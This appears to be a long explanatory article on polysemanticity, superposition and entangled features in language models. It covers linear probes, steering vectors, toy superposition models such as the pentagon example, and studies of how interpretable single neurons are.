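# Polysemanticity and entangled features in language models: why one direction rarely isolates one meaning

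## Hidden states, directions, and what it means to change one meaning alone

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It represents each piece as a long list of numbers that reflects many properties at once. For the word "dogs", the list reflects that the word is plural, that it names an animal, and that a verb will probably follow. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside neural networks, try to find these properties separately and to change one without changing the others. This is difficult because single units of a network often respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. An edit aimed at one property also often changes another, in which case the two are entangled.

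### How a model builds a hidden state

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are short words, parts of longer words and punctuation marks, and looks up a starting vector for each. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings information to a token from the tokens before it, so the vector for "bank" can pick up something from an earlier "river". The MLP part (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately. As the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of web articles on the workings of transformers, explains, neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, write this as

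$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + \Delta^{(\ell)}$$

where $h^{(\ell)}$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$ and $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ is whatever that layer adds. The vector that a token has after a given layer is its hidden state. Gemma 2-2B, a small model from Google, has 26 layers and hidden states of 2,304 numbers, so a ten-token sentence leaves 260 hidden states to examine. After the last layer a fixed matrix turns the hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

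Neurons sit inside the MLP part. It computes thousands of weighted sums of the hidden state and passes each through a function that flattens most negative values to zero or close to it. Each result is the output of one neuron, a single number. The neuron then adds its own fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by that number. (Some papers also use "neuron" for one coordinate of the hidden state, which is a different thing.)

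Because attention mixes in the context, the same word gets a different hidden state in different sentences. Older systems such as Word2Vec gave each word a single fixed vector, so they could not distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*).

### Directions, readings and probes

A hidden state is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a fixed vector in that space, usually scaled to length 1. To read a hidden state $h$ along a direction $d$, researchers multiply their matching entries and add the products, which gives the projection $h \cdot d$. A large value means the state extends far along $d$, and zero means it is at a right angle to $d$. If both vectors have length 1, this sum is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at a right angle, and −1 if they point in opposite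 directions. A subspace is the set of all points that can be reached by combining a few directions. For example, two non-parallel directions on a tabletop can be combined to reach any point on it.

There are two common ways to find a direction associated with a property such as plural subjects. The simpler one subtracts the average hidden state for sentences with singular subjects from the average for sentences with plural subjects. The other trains a linear probe, a classifier that computes $w \cdot h + b$ from the hidden state $h$ and classifies the subject as plural if the result is above zero. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to fit the labels, and a fair test then uses sentences from outside the training set. If the probe does well on that test, a weighted sum of the hidden state is enough to recover the property, but the model itself may not use that sum.

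### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that meanings correspond to directions goes back to word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The evidence was patchy even for word vectors. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one well-known set solved 75% of the analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one. The idea has spread anyway. They counted five papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" up to 2022, and 612 by December 2025.

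Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, state the hypothesis as a formula. Let $z_i$ be the value of feature $i$ for a given text, for instance 1 if the text mentions an animal and 0 if it does not, and let $a_i$ be the direction that belongs to that feature. Then

$$h = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_m a_m$$

so a hidden state is a weighted sum of feature directions and nothing else.

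This leaves much open, including what counts as a feature. Lee and colleagues give the example of a small model trained on move records from the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. Someone who tried only the first kind of probe would have concluded that the model does not represent the board linearly.

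The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis covers every feature a network uses, while the weak version covers some of them. Lee and colleagues consider the strong version refuted because some models arrange the days of the week around a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version is hard to refute because a defender can dismiss any counterexample as a feature it was never meant to cover. They propose limiting the claim to one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one set of texts. That seems right, though it gives up the generality that made the hypothesis attractive. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, add that a circle inside a two-dimensional subspace is still compatible with a looser sense of "linear", which does not require a feature to be one-dimensional.

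Adding up one vector per word loses word order. "The actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" contain the same words, so they get the same sum. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) argue from cases like this that hidden states must bind each word to its place in the sentence before summing.

Saurez and colleagues use the architecture to explain why a network full of nonlinear steps might still have linear features. The final matrix and parts of attention are linear maps, so a feature that passes through them has to be available to a linear map. Their proof is narrower than it sounds, because it covers only features that a linear map can already decode. Their experiment is more informative. They trained a two-layer transformer on modular division, with a nonlinear output stage instead of the usual matrix. The model reached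 about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. Some training runs did produce linear structure, and in those the probe worked. So networks can work without linear features when nothing in the architecture requires them.

### Adding, removing and swapping

To find out what a direction does, researchers change the hidden state while the model is running and watch the output. Most often, they add a vector. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, write this as $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ scales it. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) used this method with clear success, adding a direction for output language that made models from several families switch the language they wrote in.

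Removing a direction means subtracting the hidden state's component along it: $h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$. The reading along $d$ is then exactly zero, but other directions may still carry the same information. In the language experiments, removal did not completely erase the information about which language to use. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports a more selective effect in OLMo-2 7B, where removing the direction for one moral category damaged the model's continuations for that category more than for the others. The test used only 48 prompts and did not include a comparison against random directions, so some of the damage may come from removing any stable direction.

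The interchange intervention replaces part of one hidden state with the same part of another. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and save the part of the hidden state that is supposed to hold the continent. Then they run it on "Paris is in the continent of", replace the same part with the saved one, and check whether the answer changes from "Europe" to "Asia". The inserted values come from a real input, which is an advantage over adding a vector. A vector with a large $\alpha$ can push a hidden state to where no text would put it, and Shafran and Geva found that the model's writing becomes less fluent as the push grows.

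### How one edit leaks into another reading

Suppose hidden states had only two dimensions, with the unit directions plural = (1, 0) and animal = (0.6, 0.8). The cosine between them is 0.6, which makes an angle of about 53 degrees. Take a state that consists of one unit of animal and no plural, $h = (0.6, 0.8)$. Its reading along the animal direction is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. Now add 2 units of plural. The state becomes (2.6, 0.8), and the animal reading becomes 2.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.2. It has risen by 1.2, although the edit concerned only number. In general, for unit directions $v$ and $u$ at an angle $\theta$,

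$$(h + \alpha v) \cdot u = h \cdot u + \alpha \cos\theta$$

so the leak is the amount added times the cosine of the angle.

Removing one meaning's direction can also change another meaning. The original state contains no plural, but its reading along the plural direction is 0.6 because the animal direction points partly along it. Removing the plural direction leaves (0, 0.8) and lowers the animal reading from 1 to 0.64.

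*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the standard solution, defining disentanglement as feature directions at right angles, so that changing one leaves the others untouched. But right angles between features are not strictly necessary. Garg and colleagues distinguish the direction along which a model stores a feature from the probe that reads it, which can be a different vector. In the toy example, the probe (0, 1.25) gives an animal reading of 1 both before and after the plural edit, because the probe is at a right angle to the plural direction. Whether editing one feature changes the reading of another depends on the dot product of the first feature's direction and the second feature's probe. Garg and colleagues even construct cases in which all the feature directions nearly coincide and linear probes still recover each feature. A cosine of 0.6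 between two directions is therefore a sign of possible interference, and how much harm it does depends on how the later layers read the state.

This stops working when a third feature lies in the same plane, pointing in another direction. A probe for animal would then have to be at right angles to two different directions, and only (0, 0) satisfies that condition. A model with more features than dimensions always has this problem. It can keep each leak small (two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02), but small leaks from many active features add up. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at a time, the number of dimensions needed to keep every linear reading accurate grows roughly as $k^2 \log m$. With nonlinear decoding, $k \log(m/k)$ is enough.

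Yao and colleagues also point out that the cosine depends on how the coordinates are scaled. If the second coordinate is doubled, the animal direction becomes (0.6, 1.6), and its cosine with the plural direction falls from 0.6 to about 0.35. The matching probe shrinks to (0, 0.625) and gives the same readings. Directions and probes change in opposite ways when the coordinates change, so measuring the angle between a direction and a probe assumes a particular geometry.

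### Cause and isolation

Changing one meaning alone requires changing the targeted factor while leaving the others unchanged. Huang and colleagues call the first requirement cause and the second isolation, and they score both on the model's answers. For cause, they count how often an interchange gives the targeted attribute the value from the other input, as when the model's answer places Paris in Asia. For isolation, they apply the same interchange to questions about other attributes and count how often the answer stays correct. For example, the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

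They then average the two scores. This average needs careful interpretation because an intervention that does nothing still gets 0.5, from a cause score of 0 and a perfect isolation score of 1. Replacing the whole hidden state would ideally get 0.5 too, with a cause score of 1 and an isolation score of 0. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, use a similar pair of scores, completeness and selectivity, but combine them by the harmonic mean, $2CS/(C+S)$, which is zero if either score is zero. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) keeps that formula and takes its scores from a separate probe applied to the edited hidden state. A probe can detect a complete change that never appears in the model's output, so probe-based scores measure a somewhat different kind of success from scores based on the model's answers.

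A test of isolation also covers only the factors that someone checked. An edit that changes a city's country but not its language or time zone might still change the tone of the answer.

### Why a good detector can be a poor control

Lee and colleagues complain that the literature conflates two claims about a feature, that it forms in the hidden state, where a probe can read it, and that the rest of the network uses it. Both can hold for the same direction. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of Gemma 2-2B for data in JSON format, and it wrapped every answer in code-block marks. They built a direction by subtracting the model's output weights for the code-block mark from those for an opening brace. Readings along this direction separated wrapped from unwrapped answers. Adding 3.5 units of it in layers 20 to 25 removed the wrapping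 every time, while none of 100 random directions had any effect.

The results were different for invented facts. When asked for the capital of Norlandia, which does not exist, the same model often makes one up. From layer 5 on, a linear probe perfectly distinguished made-up names from real ones. Yet adding the direction between the two groups' averages made the model refuse less often and invent more. A second detecting direction, built from output weights, cut inventions from about 70% to about 40%, but its cosine with the direction that produces refusals was only 0.12. Galeone and colleagues tested whether such a low cosine is a sign that a behaviour resists control and concluded that it is not, because the code-block habit also has a direction computed from averages that is nearly at a right angle to the one that works.

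Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a similar gap in Gemma 3 4B. At layer 18, they could read whether a prompt described a gain or loss as still open or already settled ("realized"), a difference that affects how people gamble. Adding the direction for this difference at five strengths, one of them in reverse, left the median bet unchanged each time. This result is harder to interpret because, when they asked the model outright to label the prompts, pushing along a closely related direction raised the share of "realized" answers only from 14% to about 20%. The direction may have been a poor way to change the concept in the model, in which case the unchanged bets are little evidence about whether the concept affects betting.

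Shafran and Geva offer an explanation for such gaps, based on tests of four models and 50 concepts. For small pushes, the effect on a concept is the product of capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity is how strongly the output reacts to any movement along the direction. Responsiveness is whether words for the concept already have some probability in the context, and alignment is whether the output moves towards those words or somewhere else. Low capacity cut the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could make the push suppress the concept it was meant to promote.

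Much of the trouble with probes comes from their capacity to use directions that have little influence on the model's output. The output is sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions out of thousands, depending on the model, but a probe learns whatever predicts the label. When Shafran and Geva confined their probes to the sensitive directions, median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, and steering improved by between 17% and 118%.

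The effect of a push also depends on context. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", Shafran and Geva pushed towards "green" at different tokens. A push at the earlier word "green" had 3.2 times the effect of a push at the final token, even though the final token had the higher capacity. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine below 0.2. Saurez and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a feature keeps one direction across contexts. Both may be right, since Saurez and colleagues' argument is about reading a feature, while Shafran and Geva measured what it takes to change the output.

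### Terms that are easy to confuse

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Polysemanticity | One neuron or direction responds to several unrelated things | A single neuron responds to legal text and to DNA sequences. |
| Superposition | A model stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not at right angles | A layer with 2,304 dimensions holds 10,000 features. |
| Polysemy | One word has several senses | "Bank" is a lender in one sentence and a riverside in another. |
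| Entanglement | Changing one factor also changes another, whatever the cause | Adding plural to a hidden state raises its animal reading. |
| Semantic factor | Any one aspect of meaning or grammar that someone might want to change alone | The country of "Paris" is one factor and its language is another. |
| Semantic role | The part a participant plays in an event | In "The cat was chased by the dog", the dog is the agent, the one who acts. |
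| Grammatical role | The place of a phrase in the sentence | In "The cat was chased by the dog", the subject is "the cat". |

Polysemanticity can occur without superposition, although researchers often treat it as proof of superposition. For example, with the outputs of two neurons as coordinates, a model could store one feature along (0.6, 0.8) and another along (−0.8, 0.6). These directions are at a right angle and there are as many dimensions as features, so the features are not in superposition. Each neuron still responds to both features, but rotating the axes would separate them completely.

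Features can be entangled even when their directions don't overlap. Huang and colleagues note that a city's country entails its continent. An edit that moves Paris from France to Japan should therefore also move it to Asia. If the model still answered "Europe", the edit would have isolated the country but made the model contradict itself.

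## A small model that stores five features in two dimensions

A network with more features than dimensions must let some of them interfere or drop the less useful ones. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a small network to find out when features interfere. They found that the trained network keeps only as many features as it has dimensions when the features are common, but keeps more when they are rare and lets their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The model is a "toy" because the researchers invented the features, so they could compare the network's inputs with its outputs.

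### What the network does

The input $x$ is a list of $m$ numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ compresses the list into a hidden state of $d$ numbers, $h = Wx$. Column $i$ of $W$, written $w_i$, is the direction of feature $i$, so $h$ is a weighted sum of feature directions, as the linear representation hypothesis assumes.

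The network then has to rebuild the input from $h$. It uses the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged, an offset $b_i$ for each feature (the bias), and ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}W x + b)$$

To compute $x'_i$, the model takes the dot product of $h$ and $w_i$, adds $b_i$, and sets negative results to zero. The dot product equals $x_i\,(w_i \cdot w_i)$ plus interference of $x_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j)$ from every other active feature $j$. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, with each feature's error weighted by an importance that the researchers assign.

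### Why rare features can share a dimension

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. The first feature has direction +1 and the second −1, so $h = x_1 - x_2$. The network recovers the first as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. If each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability $p$, recovery fails only when both are active and cancel out, so the total expected squared error is $2p^2$. Storing only the first feature and always outputting zero for the second gives an expected error of $p$. For features active 5% of the time, the error is 0.005 if they share the dimension and 0.05 if one is dropped.

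The model needs the ReLU to recover the features accurately. The best linear decoder explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are, while the ReLU decoder explains about 95% at $p = 0.05$. A linear probe can therefore score badly on a feature that the network stores almost perfectly.

Elhage and colleagues give a more general account. For a version of the network without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

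$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\|w_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(w_j\cdot w_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second is the price of overlap. In this linear version, the price is always too high to represent more features than there are dimensions. With a ReLU and a single feature active at full strength, each overlap term becomes $I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot w_i + b_j)^2$. Negative overlaps then cost nothing, and a slightly negative bias makes small positive ones free as well. What remains is mostly the cost of inputs with several active features. These become scarce quickly: with five independent features, two or more are active in 26% of inputs if each is active 20% of the time, but in only 8% if each is active 10% of the time.

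### How the arrangement changes with sparsity

Elhage and colleagues trained the network on five features of unequal importance with a two-dimensional hidden state. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it kept four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

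The changes between arrangements tend to be abrupt. In another experiment, five equally important features were each active 5% of the time and formed a regular pentagon. When the researchers made one feature rarer, its neighbours moved towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement switched to one that put the other four features in two opposite pairs and left out the rare one. Gradient descent, the usual training method, often got stuck in the worse of the two arrangements, so the researchers trained each network several times and kept the best.

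Features formed similar shapes in larger versions of the model. With 400 features and 30 dimensions, they formed opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, with each group at right angles to the others. Elhage and colleagues suspected that these shapes were partly specific to the toy model, and later work supports this. The arrangements change when the loss function changes or when features tend to occur together.

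### The pentagon in numbers

Five directions of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart and numbered around the circle, represent the five features. Neighbours such as 1 and 2 have a dot product of $\cos 72° = 0.309$, while features two steps apart, such as 1 and 3, have a dot product of $\cos 144° = -0.809$. Every bias is −0.309, which is just enough to cancel the leak from one fully active neighbour.

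If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, its reading is 1 and the bias lowers it to 0.691. The readings for features 2 and 5 are 0.309, which the bias lowers to exactly zero. The readings for features 3 and 4 are −0.809, and the ReLU sets them to zero. The network recovers only the active feature, though at reduced strength. Trained networks compensate with slightly longer directions. With a length of about 1.2 and a bias of −0.447, the output for a fully active feature would be exactly 1.

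Two active features can turn out very differently, depending on which two they are:

| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each neighbour adds 0.309 to the other's reading, which exactly offsets the bias. This fits what Elhage and colleagues found when they trained networks on features that always occurred together. The networks put such features at right angles if there was room, and side by side if there was not. Features that never occurred together ended up opposite each other.

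In the last row, features 1 and 3 each have a value of 1 − 0.809 = 0.191 before the bias. The bias subtracts more than that, so neither appears in the output. Feature 2 is absent from the input, but it is a neighbour of both, so its value is 0.309 + 0.309 = 0.618. The bias reduces this to 0.309, which leaves feature 2 as the only feature in the output.

A better decoder would not help, because $w_1 + w_3 = 0.618\,w_2$, so features 1 and 3 together produce the same hidden state as feature 2 alone at strength 0.618. Shi and colleagues give a similar case with three directions 120 degrees apart, where activating all three features equally gives the zero vector, the same state as activating none.

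### Reading and steering in the pentagon

Reading the hidden state along $w_2$ to detect feature 2 will therefore produce false positives. A reading of 0.618 could mean that feature 2 is fairly active, or that features 1 and 3 are both fully active.

Steering has a worse problem, because adding one feature's direction can activate a different feature first. Suppose the state contains only feature 1 and someone adds $\alpha w_3$ to bring in feature 3. Feature 2 appears as soon as $\alpha$ exceeds zero, with an output of $0.309\alpha$. Feature 1 weakens and is gone at $\alpha \approx 0.85$. Feature 3 appears only beyond $\alpha \approx 1.12$, because the added vector must first offset both the negative leak from feature 1 and the bias. It stays weaker than feature 2 until $\alpha \approx 1.62$. At $\alpha = 1$, the only active output is therefore feature 2, which was neither in the original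 state nor the feature being added.

Removing a feature's direction can also change the outputs for other features, even when the feature itself is absent. When only feature 1 is active, removing the component along $w_2$, the direction for feature 2, lowers the output for feature 1 from 0.691 to 0.595 and makes feature 5 appear at 0.25.

The pentagon works well for the inputs the model was trained on. If each feature is active 5% of the time, only about 2% of inputs have two or more active features, and half of the possible pairs are harmless neighbours. But adding feature 3 to a state that already contains feature 1 creates a rare combination that the pentagon handles badly. Steering a language model could cause the same problem whenever it combines features that seldom occur together in ordinary text.

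### How many features fit

Two dimensions have unusually little room for separate directions. In a space of $d$ dimensions, only $d$ directions can be at right angles to one another, but far more can be nearly at right angles when $d$ is large. Garg and colleagues include a standard argument for this. If every entry of each direction is chosen at random to be $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$, the chance that two directions have a cosine outside $\pm\mu$ is at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. There is therefore a set of about $e^{d\mu^2/4}$ directions in which every pair has a cosine within $\pm\mu$.

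For the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2-2B and an overlap limit of 0.2, this guarantees about ten billion directions. With a limit of 0.1, it guarantees only about 300, fewer than the 2,304 that fit at right angles. Exponentially many features can fit, but the number guaranteed at realistic sizes depends heavily on how much overlap later layers can tolerate.

The tolerable overlap shrinks as more features become active. If each of $k$ active features adds an error of at most $\mu$ to a reading, the total error can reach $k\mu$, so keeping it below $\varepsilon$ requires $\mu = \varepsilon/k$. Substituting this into the formula above gives Garg and colleagues' upper bound of about $k^2 \log m$ dimensions.

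They also prove that at least on the order of $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}$ dimensions are necessary, so no other choice of directions and probes could do much better. The proof uses a table of dot products, with a row for each probe and a column for each feature direction. With too few dimensions, every large group of features must contain a pair that interferes noticeably. Counting those pairs shows that some probe must have noticeable interference from at least $2k$ features. For at least $k$ of them, the interference has the same sign, so an input that activates those $k$ features together pushes the probe's reading past the permitted error. Adding a bias and a ReLU to each probe hardly changes the result.

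This result is compatible with the toy model, in which the ReLU made sharing possible, because Garg and colleagues require every reading to be accurate for every combination of $k$ features, while the toy network only has to do well on average. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that with random directions and any one fixed set of $k$ active features, about $k \log m$ dimensions are enough for accurate linear readings with high probability. For a million features, with ten active and a permitted error of 0.5, the construction that covers every combination needs about 22,000 dimensions. Vompa's formula, without noise and with a 1% chance of failure, gives about 1,500. A language model of ordinary width could meet the second requirement and still have inaccurate readings for some unusual combinations.

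Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) found a similar scaling in *Emergent phases of superposition*, where they trained the same toy model with 10,000 equally important features, 50 of them active on average. Narrow networks represented some features and dropped the rest, although nothing distinguished the two groups beforehand. As the width grew, more features gained a direction until all of them had one. The width at which every feature had a direction grew roughly as $E \log(m/E)$, where $E$ is the average number of active features.

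### Which features get a dimension

In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues explain why some features share and others do not. They define the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{(w_i\cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2}$$

which is the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself. It is 1 for a feature at right angles to all the others. In the pentagon it is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²) = 0.4, and five features at 0.4 use up exactly two dimensions. The total can never exceed the number of dimensions, so capacity is a budget.

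Ideally, training allocates the model's limited capacity where it reduces the loss most. If two features share dimensions, a little more capacity must reduce the loss by the same amount for either one, since otherwise moving some from one to the other would lower the loss. A feature gets a full dimension to itself if, even at that point, more capacity for it would reduce the loss by more than this shared amount. It gets no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce the loss by less.

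Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features. Sharing dimensions helps only if the features' kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average square, and it is high for quantities that are usually zero and occasionally large. A feature that equals $+1$ or $-1$ with total probability $p$, and zero otherwise, has a kurtosis of $1/p$. So if it is active more than a third of the time, it gets a whole dimension or none. If it is active 5% of the time, its kurtosis is 20, and such features share dimensions when their importance is between about 10% and 100% of the level at which a feature gets a full dimension.

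Scherlis and colleagues' network computes something new from its inputs, whereas Elhage and colleagues' ReLU network only stores them. Both keep the most important features separate, let moderately important ones share dimensions, and drop the rest, which makes the pattern more credible than either model would alone. But Scherlis and colleagues' network forms one large group of overlapping features, while the ReLU network forms small polygons. Capacity measures only geometry, so the pentagon can use all of its capacity and still confuse features 1 and 3 active together with feature 2 active alone.

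### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage of room

Researchers had noticed neurons with unrelated triggers well before superposition was offered as an explanation. The earliest mention that *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites is from 2016, in work on image models. Superposition would produce such neurons, but so would other causes.

One reason a coordinate can mix several features is that the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. In the toy model, only the dot products between feature directions affect the output, so rotating the whole pentagon has no effect on it. The rotation determines which features contribute to the first coordinate of $h$, and that coordinate will usually mix several of them whether or not the features overlap. The coordinates of a transformer's hidden states are similarly arbitrary. Multiplying the hidden states by an invertible matrix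 and undoing this in the weights that follow gives an equivalent model with different coordinates, so mixed coordinates are unsurprising there too.

Neurons in the MLP part are different because each passes through its own nonlinear function, which gives training some reason to line features up with them. The reason can be weak. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a network that multiplies two numbers by using

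$$xy = \tfrac14\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right]$$

Its neurons respond to $x + y$ and $x - y$, so each responds to both inputs even though there are only two quantities to represent. A rotation would separate $x$ and $y$, but it cannot separate features in superposition. According to the essay, this probably does not explain neurons that respond to plainly unrelated things, and a substantial share of those are due to superposition.

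Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that neurons can also become polysemantic by chance, even when there are enough of them for every feature to have its own. Before training, each feature happens to correlate slightly more with one neuron than with the rest. If training also favours sparse activity, that neuron tends to become the only one that represents the feature. Two features that start out most correlated with the same neuron can therefore both end up represented by it. If they have opposite signs on that neuron, the ReLU removes the negative interference between them, so training does not separate them.

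For $m$ features and $N$ neurons, a given pair of features starts on the same neuron with probability $1/N$, and half of those pairs have opposite signs. This predicts about $m^2/4N$ polysemantic neurons. With 256 features, the formula gives 64 for 256 neurons and still 4 for 4,096 neurons. Small trained networks roughly followed it. But these networks were trained on inputs that contained one feature at a time, so two features on the same neuron never interfered. Features that often occur together would interfere, and training would then tend to separate them. It is unclear how many accidental pairs would remain in a language model.

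*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) gives further evidence that the starting point matters. Networks whose biases started at a negative value learned more single-feature neurons without increasing the loss, even when they had fewer neurons than features. Some of the mixing in ordinary networks may therefore come from how training begins.

### What carries over to language models

The toy model shows that ordinary training can produce superposition, and one mechanism by which it does. It cannot show how common superposition is in a language model, whose features nobody has listed in advance. Elhage and colleagues wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Four years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. It notes that methods such as sparse autoencoders can find interpretable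 features even where there is no superposition, so finding them does not confirm the hypothesis.

The best evidence for a connection comes from *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025). When many directions share $d$ dimensions, their average squared overlap is about $1/d$, so the toy model predicts that the loss falls in proportion to $1/d$. Across four families of open language models, the part of the loss that depends on width fell roughly as $d^{-0.91}$. Shi and colleagues point out that this work treats tokens as the features and examines the final matrix that scores them. Overlap there is unavoidable because vocabularies have many more tokens than hidden states have dimensions, and it is little evidence of how the layers between input and output represent meanings.

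Researchers can also misread how a toy model works. Shi and colleagues describe a network with 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. It beat a network that handled 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. Later work traced the advantage to an accidental mixing of the features in the task. Without the mixing, the advantage disappeared, and a network trained on the usual squared error computed half the features and ignored the rest. Features shared neurons again when researchers penalised large errors more heavily, using the fourth power of the error. Each feature then used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron helped compute 10 to 12 features.

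## Whether single neurons carry one meaning

Researchers can list every feature that a neuron in a toy network helps to compute, but in a language model they have to infer a neuron's role from the texts that activate it and from what happens when they change its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a neuron for the concept of blue as one whose output would be large at the word "blue" and close to zero everywhere else, and changing that output would move the model's writing towards or away from blue things. Many neurons seem to fail to meet this kind of description because they are also active on unrelated things.

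For years, this led many interpretability researchers to treat single neurons as a poor unit of study. But several studies in October and November 2026, using newer models and better tools, found that a short description covered the main role of most neurons they examined.

### Image neurons with unrelated triggers

A well-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, responds strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers studied such neurons by collecting the photographs that activated them most and by using feature visualisation, in which a program alters an artificial image step by step to raise the neuron's output. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions image neurons that respond to both poetry and dice. It also cites work from 2013 in which single neurons were no easier to interpret than random combinations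 of neurons.

*Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, traced the connections between InceptionV1's neurons and found that a neuron that detected cars fed into many later neurons that seemed to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues concluded that the network stored "car" as a combination of these dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. This became the standard example of superposition in a real network.

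*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons with other directions in AlexNet, another early image network. Explanations based on neurons captured less of what the network did, and were harder to understand, than explanations based on principal components, the directions along which the network's activations varied most.

### Language models up to 2025

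In 2023, a team at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model with about 307,000 of them. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron based on texts that activated it, and a model then predicted the neuron's outputs from the explanation alone. The explanations accounted for more than half of the variance in the outputs of only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. An explanation may predict poorly because the neuron responds to unrelated things, or because GPT-4 missed a simple pattern.

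Anthropic researchers tried a different test in the same year, rating the neurons of a one-layer language model from 0 to 14. Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The Transformer Circuits Thread article on that model concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding".

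*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet (2024). It compared 100 random neurons with 100 random features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to find more interpretable directions. The neurons were significantly harder to interpret, and those in a smaller sample inspected by hand typically responded in several unrelated contexts. The researchers also looked for the neuron that best matched each of a random set of features and found almost no resemblance in meaning. Examining the neurons one at a time would therefore not have revealed these features.

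Later methods gave each neuron several descriptions. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) collects 1,000 texts on which a neuron's average output is in the top 1%, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and has a language model describe each group. PRISM gave descriptions as different as quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles to a GPT-2 XL neuron that the OpenAI team had labelled "possibly monosemantic".

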